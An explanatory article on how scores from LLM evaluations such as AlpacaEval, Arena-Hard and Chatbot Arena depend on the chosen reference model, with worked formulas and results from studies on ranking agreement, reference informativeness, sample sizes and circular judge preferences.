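# How much AI evaluation scores depend on the reference model, and how to measure that dependence

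## What does it mean to score one model against another?

Developers and independent evaluators often score a language model (the test model) by comparing it with another one (the reference model, which many papers call the baseline or the anchor). They give both models the same prompts and show each pair of answers to a judge, who may be a person or a third language model. The test model's score is its win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer.

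Suppose a test model, T, wins 75% of prompts against reference model A and 40% against reference model B, with the same prompts, judge and answers from T in both comparisons. These win rates show how T compares with each reference model, but not whether T's answers are good, since A may be very poor and B excellent. Together, they suggest that B is stronger than A, though the two haven't been compared directly.

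Evaluators publish at least four kinds of score that depend on a reference model. In the formulas below, R is the reference model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

- A win rate against one opponent counts the prompts on which the judge prefers T: (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts.
- A rating within a pool gives every model i a strength uᵢ, chosen to fit the results of many matches: P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ).
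- A log-likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text: log P_T(text) − log P_R(text).
- A predicted score estimates T's result on a whole benchmark from a few of its answers and the records of earlier models: ŷ = h(T's answers to m questions; results of n earlier models), where h is some prediction rule.

The earlier models in the last formula form the reference population.

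### Win rates and log-odds

A tie usually counts as half a win. If T wins 70 prompts out of 100, ties 10 and loses 20, its win rate is 75%. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had their judges grade each pair on a five-step scale from clear loss to clear win. To compute win rates, they reduced the grades to win, tie or loss, so a narrow win counted as much as a clear one.

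The main reason to use a single opponent is that it requires fewer matches. Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 231 matches, while comparing one of them with each of the others takes 21. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks, therefore score every model against one fixed opponent.

Win rates are awkward to add and subtract because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Log-odds have no such limits. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. A win rate of 40% gives log-odds of −0.41, and an even match gives zero. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds back to probability. It is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising them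 from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%.

### Ratings within a pool

The Bradley-Terry model uses this curve. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each competitor i has one strength number, uᵢ, and the log-odds that i beats j are uᵢ − uⱼ.

For the invented models, this puts T's strength 1.10 above A's and 0.41 below B's. B's strength must then be about 1.50 above A's, which gives B a predicted win rate of 82% against A. An evaluator can check that prediction by comparing A and B directly. If B won on only 60% of prompts, no three strengths could reproduce all three win rates.

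Where the Bradley-Terry model holds, changing the reference shifts every test model's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the Bradley-Terry model assumes transitivity, meaning that if the judge prefers one model to a second and the second to a third, the judge also prefers the first to the third. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard case in which this fails and no set of strengths can match the results. They also note that a pool of n competitors has n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model describes with only n − 1 free numbers. For 22 models, it describes 231 probabilities with 21 numbers.

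The best-known rating of this kind comes from a public website where visitors type any prompt they like, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The site at first published Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It switched to Bradley-Terry strengths because they are better for statistical estimation; Elo ratings depend heavily on the order of the games. The site, now called Arena, still fits a Bradley-Terry model. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it added terms to the model for two biases in one new stream of votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had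 written the earlier part of the conversation.

Predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding 5 to every strength doesn't change them, and someone has to choose which strength counts as zero. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that the site normally multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1000 before reporting them, which puts them in the range of chess ratings without affecting the predictions. A reader therefore can't interpret one model's rating without knowing another model's rating on the same scale.

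### Questions in place of opponents

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, uses the same curve but replaces the opponent with a question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test taker of ability θ has a σ(θ − b) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty b. An AI model with ability 1 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 right 27% of the time. Fitting the Rasch model estimates abilities and difficulties together from a table of which questions each test taker answered correctly.

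*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes two common extensions. One gives each question a slope a, so the chance of a correct answer becomes σ(a(θ − b)). A question with a steep slope separates strong from weak test takers sharply. The other adds a floor for lucky guesses, around 25% on a question with four options.

In the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about ability. When slopes differ between questions, it also matters which questions the model got right. Suppose a test has two questions, both of difficulty 0, with slopes of 2 and 0.5. Two models each score 50%, but the one that answers only the steep question correctly gets a best-fitting ability of 0.86, while the one that answers only the shallow question correctly gets −0.86. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluators mean by capability, warns that readers will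 misinterpret such estimates if evaluators switch from reporting accuracy to reporting ability without explaining the change.

Whole benchmarks can also take the place of single questions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 scores to estimate one capability number for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. Here too the zero is a convention, as is the size of the unit, and they set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Ho and colleagues concede that these numbers mean little in isolation, and suggest measuring gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". The model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4.

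### Likelihood ratios, predicted scores and priors

A log-likelihood ratio compares two models without a judge. Each model assigns a probability to the same piece of text, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. If T gives an answer a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.005, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. If a different reference model gives it 0.04, the logarithm is −0.69, so the score changes from positive to negative even though T's probability is the same.

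Researchers predict benchmark scores because running a full benchmark is expensive, often requiring thousands of answers from each new model. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) uses stored answers from earlier models to predict a new model's score from fewer answers. One of the paper's comparison methods relies on the reference population alone, predicting that the new model will score the average of the earlier models. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, this prediction missed the true score by 9.3 percentage points on average, compared with 9.6 for an estimate using the new model's score on 16 questions.

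That average is a crude prior, an assumption made about the answer before the test model's own data come in. Most estimates combine a prior with those data. Suppose earlier models average 60% on some benchmark, and an evaluator gives that average the weight of 20 questions, 12 of them right. If T then answers 8 out of 10 questions correctly, the combined estimate is (12 + 8) / (20 + 10), or 67%. If T instead answers 160 out of 200 correctly, the estimate is 172 / 220, or 78%. T got 80% right in both cases, but the prior had two thirds of the weight in the short test and about a tenth in the long one.

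Priors are not always labelled as priors. When Ho and colleagues fit their capability numbers, they add a small penalty on large values, which is a routine way to keep a fit stable. The penalty acts mathematically as a prior that pulls the estimates towards zero.

### Comparing two rankings

To find out how much a change of reference matters, researchers rank the same models twice and measure how well the rankings agree. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With no ties,

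tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings of four models are A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In a large pool, even a high tau can leave many pairs in opposite order. With 22 models, a tau of 0.90 means that the rankings disagree on about a dozen of the 231 pairs. Tau also gives swaps at the top and bottom of the table equal weight, although most readers care far more about the top.

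### Three routes of dependence

A reference model can affect a score in three ways. It can define the quantity that the score measures, determine how precisely differences show up, or supply information that was missing from the test model's data. The remedy depends on which of these is happening.

T's 75% against A depends on A by definition. It measures how often the judge prefers T to A, and a million more prompts would only measure that same quantity more exactly. Whether a model is better than X is a legitimate question, and it may be the only one that matters to a company deciding whether to replace X. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend looking for a natural opponent of this kind before choosing an arbitrary one. For example, a team with a new training method should compare it with the similar method that already exists, and should avoid drawing conclusions about other pairs of models.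 It is a mistake, though, to read "better than X" as "good". Chatbot Arena lets voters choose "both are bad", but a ranking by relative strength cannot express that judgment, so the best model in a bad pool still ranks first.

The choice of reference can also make a comparison less precise, which is a separate problem. Suppose T and a rival differ by 0.5 in Bradley-Terry strength. Against a reference midway between them, they win 56% and 44% of prompts, a gap of 12 points. Against a reference 3 units above that midpoint, they win 6.0% and 3.7%, a gap of 2.3 points. Random variation in win rates also shrinks near the edge of the scale, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gap, so an evaluator using the stronger reference needs about five and a half times as many prompts to see the difference equally clearly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw this effect when they used OpenAI's o3, the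 strongest of their 22 models, as the reference. On roughly 500 of 750 prompts, o3 beat all 21 other models, so those prompts didn't help rank them. The quantity being measured may still be sensible in such cases, and more prompts or a better-matched reference will recover the lost detail.

The third route is borrowed information, which enters a score through priors and anything else an evaluator has learned from other models. It can make the score more accurate, as the LegalBench figures suggest, but it can also pull an unusual model's score towards that of a typical model. Its influence shrinks as the test model gives more answers. To judge how much a particular score depends on borrowed information, an evaluator needs to know the prior's share of the estimate. Atmospheric scientists get this share from a matrix called the averaging kernel.

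All three can apply to a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index built on the method of Ho and colleagues. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between them. The index's precision depends on the benchmarks, because results near 0% or 100% barely separate models. And because a single fit covers all the data, new results for some models change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which can slightly shift another model's index value even if its own results haven't changed.

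## How far do rankings move when the reference model is changed?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have each replaced their reference model at least once, and a model's score can change greatly when that happens. To test whether the ranking changes too, researchers have scored the same models against many references.

### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work

AlpacaEval began in May 2023 as a cheap substitute for human evaluation during model development. Its documentation describes a run in four steps.

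1. The test model answers 805 instructions, which come from five existing datasets.
2. The software pairs each answer with the reference model's stored answer to the same instruction. It puts the two in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever they read first.
3. A judge model reads the instruction and both answers and picks the better one.
4. The software averages the 805 preferences into a win rate, counting two identical answers as half a win each.

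The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. In January 2024 the maintainers released AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as both. They wanted a harder benchmark that better reflected the state of the art. They also replaced the judge's yes-or-no choice with the probability it gives to each option.

On a leaderboard for the first version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%, so a better model could gain less than five points. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 22% under AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge changed along with the reference, so the reference doesn't account for the whole drop, but GPT-4 hadn't become worse at following instructions.

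Judges also favor long answers. When the maintainers prompted GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. Prompting it to be concise lowered the win rate to 23%. Since March 2024, AlpacaEval has therefore reported a length-controlled win rate by default. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero to calculate the win rate. The same regression can predict a model's win rate against a different reference, but these predictions assume that results against GPT-4 Turbo carry over to other opponents.

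Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, which its developers selected automatically from Chatbot Arena conversations. The judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two models' answers on a five-step scale. It then repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that the official score counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win.

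Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page confirms that version 0.1 used the March 2023 GPT-4 as its reference. The page's table of 72 models has a top score of about 79%. Version 2.0 uses two references, one for technical prompts and one for creative writing. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) gives the original settings of both benchmarks, which the table below combines with AlpacaEval's documentation.

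| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo preview | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 (leaderboard) or GPT-4.1 (code default) |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | as above |

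Researchers don't always keep to these settings. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports results on "AlpacaEval 2" with GPT-4o as the reference, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) runs Arena-Hard against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing those numbers with the official leaderboards would mean comparing win rates against different opponents.

Both projects defended their leaderboards by showing that they agree with human rankings. At Arena-Hard's launch, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported 89.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena on 20 leading models, against 81.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. But such a comparison tests only one reference on one set of models. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its checks of the judge against human annotators don't establish whether win rates against a reference are a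 good way to evaluate models.

### Twenty-two references on the same prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how the choice of reference model affects rankings. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts, using answers that were already public. Each judge made 173,250 comparisons, for a total of 866,250. The researchers then used each of the 22 models in turn as the sole reference for ranking the whole set.

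They compared each of these rankings with two others. The all-pairs ranking is a Bradley-Terry fit to all of the same judge's decisions. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena's September 2025 ratings. Kendall's tau for the best and worst references was as follows.

| Judge | All-pairs: best | All-pairs: worst | Human: best | Human: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
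| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables, which list every reference. The paper's summary table differs slightly. For DeepSeek-V3, it lists 0.983 and 0.844 against the all-pairs ranking, and 0.562 and 0.371 against the human ranking.

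With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best reference (Gemma 3 27B) reverses the order of 5 of the 231 model pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking, and the worst reverses 21. Most references (14 of 22) reverse 11 pairs or fewer (a tau of at least 0.905). With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, the worst reference reverses 39 pairs.

The strongest model in the set, o3, is the worst reference in every column of the table. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted tau against each reference's own rank and got an inverted U, with the strongest and weakest models making the poorest references. The evidence is more consistent for strong models than for weak ones. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this set, is the second-worst reference with DeepSeek-V3 as judge (0.827) but among the best eight with GPT-OSS 120B (0.922). Judges rank the models somewhat differently, so the weakest model for one judge may not be the weakest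 for another.

Part of the curve may come from how the paper places a reference in its own ranking. The reference's score is its average win rate over all its opponents, while each opponent's score is its win rate against the reference. Suppose a reference loses narrowly to one model, which scores 52%, and easily beats the other 20. The reference's average could be 69%, which would rank it above the model that beat it. This could put a few pairs in the wrong order when the reference is fairly strong or fairly weak, but it can't explain the result for o3, because no model was stronger than o3.

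The spread was larger in a replication on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 older models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Rankings against the best references, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, had a tau of 0.964 with the all-pairs ranking, and the ranking against the worst, Falcon 40B, had 0.600. A GPT-4 Turbo preview, the kind of model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its reference, came second to last with 0.782, which means that six of the 55 model pairs were in a different order. Arena-Hard's official reference for hard prompts, o3-mini, did better and tied with DeepSeek-V3 for second place.

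The all-pairs ranking removes the influence of any one reference but keeps all of the judge's own preferences, so a reference that agrees with it more closely doesn't necessarily agree more closely with humans. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking has a tau of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and several single references do better. Using Qwen3 235B as the reference gives the second-highest tau with the human ranking (0.571) but the third-lowest with the all-pairs ranking (0.844).

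Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The all-pairs ranking's tau with the human ranking runs from 0.333 to 0.514 depending on the judge, a range of 0.181 (printed as 1.81 in the paper's text). For a given judge, the difference between the best and worst references in the summary table is 0.181 to 0.305.

That comparison exaggerates the reference's effect relative to the judge's, because the range across 22 references will usually be wider than the range across five judges. Standard deviations are fairer. Across references, the standard deviation of tau with the human ranking is between 0.042 and 0.066, depending on the judge. Across the five judges' all-pairs rankings, it is about 0.07. So it seems right to me to call the reference's effect "comparable" to the judge's, but not "larger".

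A judge can also distort a ranking in ways that an average over all pairs hides. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the top seven models on Arena-Hard v2.0 all came from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although Chatbot Arena ranked them 1st and 34th at the time.

### Why a very strong reference separates so few models

o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 prompts, two thirds of the benchmark, so those prompts did not help rank the other models. A very weak reference has the opposite problem, since nearly every model beats it.

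To measure this loss, Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a reference's informativeness. Take every prompt and every pair of test models, and check whether the two models received different verdicts against the reference:

informativeness = (cases with different verdicts) / (prompts × pairs of models).

Suppose there are three test models and two prompts. On the first prompt, one model wins clearly and the other two lose narrowly, so two of the three pairs differ. On the second, all three lose clearly, so no pair differs. Across both prompts, two of the six pairs differ, so informativeness is 2/6, or 33%.

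With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3-mini had the highest informativeness of the 22 references, at 61.1%, compared with 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 45.5% for o3. References with higher informativeness tended to produce rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variance in tau.

The rate also gives a sample size. Suppose one model is slightly better than another, so that it gets the better verdict on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test. The normal cut-offs for those two requirements are 0.842 and 1.645, and the number of informative prompts needed is

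n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 617.

Since only some prompts are informative, the benchmark needs more than 617 prompts in total. It needs about 1,012 (617 / 0.61) with o3-mini as the reference and about 1,372 (617 / 0.45) with o3. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750, which is too few to detect an edge of this size with any of the 22 references. It is large enough to detect bigger edges, such as 60%, which requires 153 informative prompts, or 251 in total with o3-mini and 341 with o3.

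These totals are optimistic for a leaderboard that reports plain win rates. Informativeness counts a narrow loss and a clear loss as different verdicts, but a plain win rate treats them alike. If only wins and losses count, the 500 prompts on which o3 beats every test model can't separate any of them. On each of the other 250, the most even split of the 21 test models is 10 against 11, which separates 110 of the 210 pairs. Informativeness then can't exceed 250/750 × 110/210, or about 17%, and the evaluator would need more than 3,500 prompts.

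Using the size of each preference reduces the number of prompts needed. In a simulation based on their data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. At average informativeness, it needed 930 prompts to detect the small edge, compared with 1,143 for the simpler test.

They also tested whether more prompts would make up for a poor reference, by ranking the models on random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts. The average single-reference ranking came closer to the human ranking as the subsets grew, and at around 600 prompts it agreed with the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking based on o3 stayed much further from the human ranking. It may need thousands of prompts, as the calculation above suggests. Circular preferences, in which no single scale fits the judge's verdicts, could also contribute,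 and more prompts wouldn't fix those.

### Models that are close together

Developers often want to compare nearly equal models, such as two versions of one model with different training. Xu and colleagues examined how well AlpacaEval does this. Over all the models on its official length-controlled leaderboard that also had Chatbot Arena ratings, tau with the human ranking was 0.869. For pairs whose AlpacaEval scores were less than 2 points apart, which is about the size of improvement that recent papers report, tau was 0.196. AlpacaEval's order matched the voters' for roughly 60% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Tau was 0.517 for pairs within 5 points and 0.730 for pairs within 10.

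The reference model can't be the only cause of this drop. MixEval, which doesn't use a reference model, fell from 0.808 over all pairs to 0.384 for pairs within 2 points, and its harder version fell from 0.867 to 0.076. Close models are hard to rank by any method, and their human ratings are uncertain too.

Judges are also inconsistent. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as a judge three times on the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, with the same instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21% of prompts from one run to another. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored with Arena-Hard's official method alongside 27 other models. A move of four places after a change of reference may therefore be due entirely to the judge's inconsistency.

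In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues varied AlpacaEval's reference, scoring 46 test models against each of 20 references with the official prompts and judge. They then compared the results with Chatbot Arena. Tau ranged from 0.673 with ChatGLM2-6B, the weakest reference, to 0.795 with Yi-34B-Chat, which is in the second-highest quarter of the models. The other 18 references gave values between 0.716 and 0.771. For pairs of models within 2 points of each other, the average tau was between −0.006 and 0.136 whichever quarter the reference came from, so no level of reference helped much in ranking close models.

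Xu and colleagues also repeated the test with human judges instead of a language model. They used a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and took the ten models that appeared most often as references. For each reference, they ranked the other models by their win rates against it. None of the ten rankings had a tau above 0.6 with the ranking from all the votes. The best reference was Claude Instant 1, at 0.583, and the worst was the GPT-4 Turbo preview that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses, at 0.399.

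Small samples explain some of this disagreement. The GPT-4 Turbo preview took part in 7,387 of these matches, an average of 117 against each of 63 possible opponents, and a win rate based on 117 votes has a standard error of up to 4.6 points. The other references had fewer votes. But noise doesn't explain why the GPT-4 Turbo preview did worst despite having the most votes. It was the best of the ten at ranking the strongest quarter of models but did badly on weaker ones, as one would expect if a reference works best on models near its own level.

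The AlpacaEval experiment supports that rule less clearly, because references from the weakest quarter gave the most accurate order within each quarter of the test models, including the strongest. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no clear strategy for choosing a reference to suit a given set of models. Together with the 22-reference experiment, their results are stronger evidence for avoiding extreme references than for any particular choice in the middle.

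### Several references at once

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real users, averages each model's results against three references: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. In the data that Xu and colleagues reproduce, the order of three strong models changes with each reference. Scores are positive when the judge prefers the test model overall.

| Test model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B | Average |
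|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.4 | 40.9 | 50.2 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.3 | 39.1 | 48.0 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | −4.3 | 37.8 | 51.3 | 28.3 |

Each of the three comes first against one of the references. The gaps within a column are only 3 to 3.5 points, so chance could account for much of the reshuffling. Even so, a benchmark with a single reference would have published one of these orders. Ranking them by average score happens to give the same order as their Chatbot Arena ratings.

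Over all 21 models, the averaged score has a tau of 0.900 with the human ranking, compared with 0.852 to 0.890 for scores from a single reference. For pairs of models that score within 2 points of each other, tau is 0.455 for the averaged score and zero or below for each single reference. This second result is weak evidence, because only 11 pairs have averaged scores that close, and the averaged score orders eight of them correctly.

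Using three references also requires three times as many judgments as using one. Xu and colleagues tested whether variety helps when the number of judgments stays the same, by giving each AlpacaEval prompt a randomly chosen reference and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The mixtures had a tau of 0.67 to 0.72 with the human ranking, no better than a typical single reference. WildBench's advantage may therefore come mostly from having more data.

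### Choosing a reference as models improve

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise anyone who needs a full ranking to pick a middling reference, using similar leaderboards as a guide, and to report its informativeness. A small trial is enough to spot a bad reference. With only ten prompts and three or more test models, estimates of informativeness correlated above 0.86 with the values from the full dataset.

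Which references count as "middling" depends on the models being compared, and the authors acknowledge that the best reference must get stronger as models improve. On the Arena-Hard v2.0 leaderboards in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), o3-mini is 12th on hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash is 19th on creative writing. Each stronger model added pushes them further down. Replacing them as references would restore precision among the leaders but make new scores incomparable with older ones, as happened to GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

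A newer reference can also be the wrong one for weaker models. Lushtaku and colleagues ran eight open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5-9B, on both versions of Arena-Hard with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The order was essentially the same on both, but these models are far apart in ability, which makes the order easier to preserve. The lowest scores bunched together on the newer version. Tiny Aya Global and Apertus-8B scored 20% and 13% against the 2023 GPT-4 on version 0.1, but both scored 2% on version 2.0. The prompts also changed, so the stronger reference is only part of the explanation. Someone developing small models would still learn more from the older version.

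The models in the 22-reference experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and tests on newer models are less direct. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) covers 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. A judge compared their correct solutions to easy problems with those of seven or eight reference models from the previous half-year. The researchers then used the judge's verdicts to predict how the new models would do on harder problems. The squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as capable as the average reference.

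The method was less dependable for earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten tests, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Up-to-date references are evidently not enough when new models work differently from old ones. But the study didn't swap one reference for another, so it can't show whether the inverted U holds for the latest models.

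Evaluators with a natural baseline, such as the method a new one is meant to improve on, don't need to worry about whether that baseline is middling. For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, because this takes no more judgments than comparing each model with an outside reference. With more models, a team can still run only the comparisons it cares about.

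Direct comparison also takes far fewer judgments. Suppose model A would beat model B on 55% of prompts, with no ties. Detecting that takes about 617 prompts, with one judgment on each, by the same calculation as before. If the team instead compares both models with a reference exactly halfway between them, then under the Bradley-Terry model A beats the reference on 52.5% of prompts and B beats it on 47.5%. The gap is still 5 points, but both win rates are now noisy. If the two sets of results are independent, the team needs about 1,230 prompts with two judgments on each, or four times as many judgments as the direct comparison.

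Xu and colleagues estimate that over 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, which trains models on people's choices between answers, report only AlpacaEval results. Those papers mostly ask whether one training method beats another on the same base model, and comparing the two methods directly would answer that with fewer judgments. But a natural baseline can't replace a leaderboard, because win rates against different baselines can't be compared. A baseline so weak that every new method beats it 95% of the time will also separate those methods as poorly as o3 separated the other 21 models.

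## Does rating all the models together remove the dependence?

A Bradley-Terry fit to matches between many pairs of models has no single reference model. Its ratings depend instead on which models are in the pool, which pairs play each other, and who judges the matches. How much this matters depends largely on whether the judge's preferences are circular.

### A circular example

Suppose a judge prefers A to B on 60% of prompts, B to C on 60%, and C to A on 60%. An evaluator who picks one of the three as the reference gives that model a score of 50% and ranks the other two by their win rates against it.

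| Reference | A's score | B's score | C's score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first once and last once, and more prompts wouldn't change that. A Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs gives a three-way tie, because each model wins 60% of its matches against one opponent and 40% against the other. The tie is fair, but it predicts 50% for every pair, which is 10 points off each actual win rate.

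Adding an exact copy of A to the pool breaks the tie. A and its copy split their matches 50–50, and the copy has the same win rates as A against B and C. C's average win rate is now (60 + 60 + 40) / 3, or 53.3%, while A and its copy average 50% and B averages 46.7%. When every pair plays the same number of matches, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models by average win rate, so the order becomes C, A, B. Their fitted strengths are 0.10, 0 and −0.10. The fit predicts that C beats B on 55% of prompts, although B actually beats C on 60%.

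Using A as the only reference also gives the ranking C, A, B. In a round robin, every model plays every other, so a model's average win rate is the average of its scores against each possible reference. The copy of A gives A twice the weight in that average, and with enough copies the ratings would approach those from A alone. A round robin therefore replaces a single reference with an equal mixture of all the models in the pool, including near-duplicates.

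If the Bradley-Terry model described the judge perfectly, a copy would change nothing, since every reference would imply the same differences in strength.

### How circular real judges are

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular preferences among 20 models on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge compared every pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. They treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

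They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts didn't fit any ranking. This includes cases in which A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to C or only ties with it. The shares for four sets of models were as follows.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 21.4% |
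| Weaker two close: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Stronger two close: Yi-34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close: Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Most of these cases involve ties. Without the tie range, the shares fall to between 0.2% and 2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and between 0.2% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would produce circles on 25% of instructions, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three matches are circular.

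A judge can have a low share and still be a poor judge. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that fixed biases of this kind explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's low share. In each of the four sets, changing the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three verdicts on over 96% of instructions.

Answer order also accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitivity. On the set of three close models, it gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. The researchers conclude that some non-transitivity comes from the judge's own criteria, but one case in 217 is weak evidence for that. Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions with the same verdicts in both orders from 217 to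 301, but it also raised the number of non-transitive ones from 68 to 153.

Much of this averages out over 805 instructions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no circle in the overall win rates among the 20 models. When they used only one judgment per pair of answers, with the answers in random order, they found a circle in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

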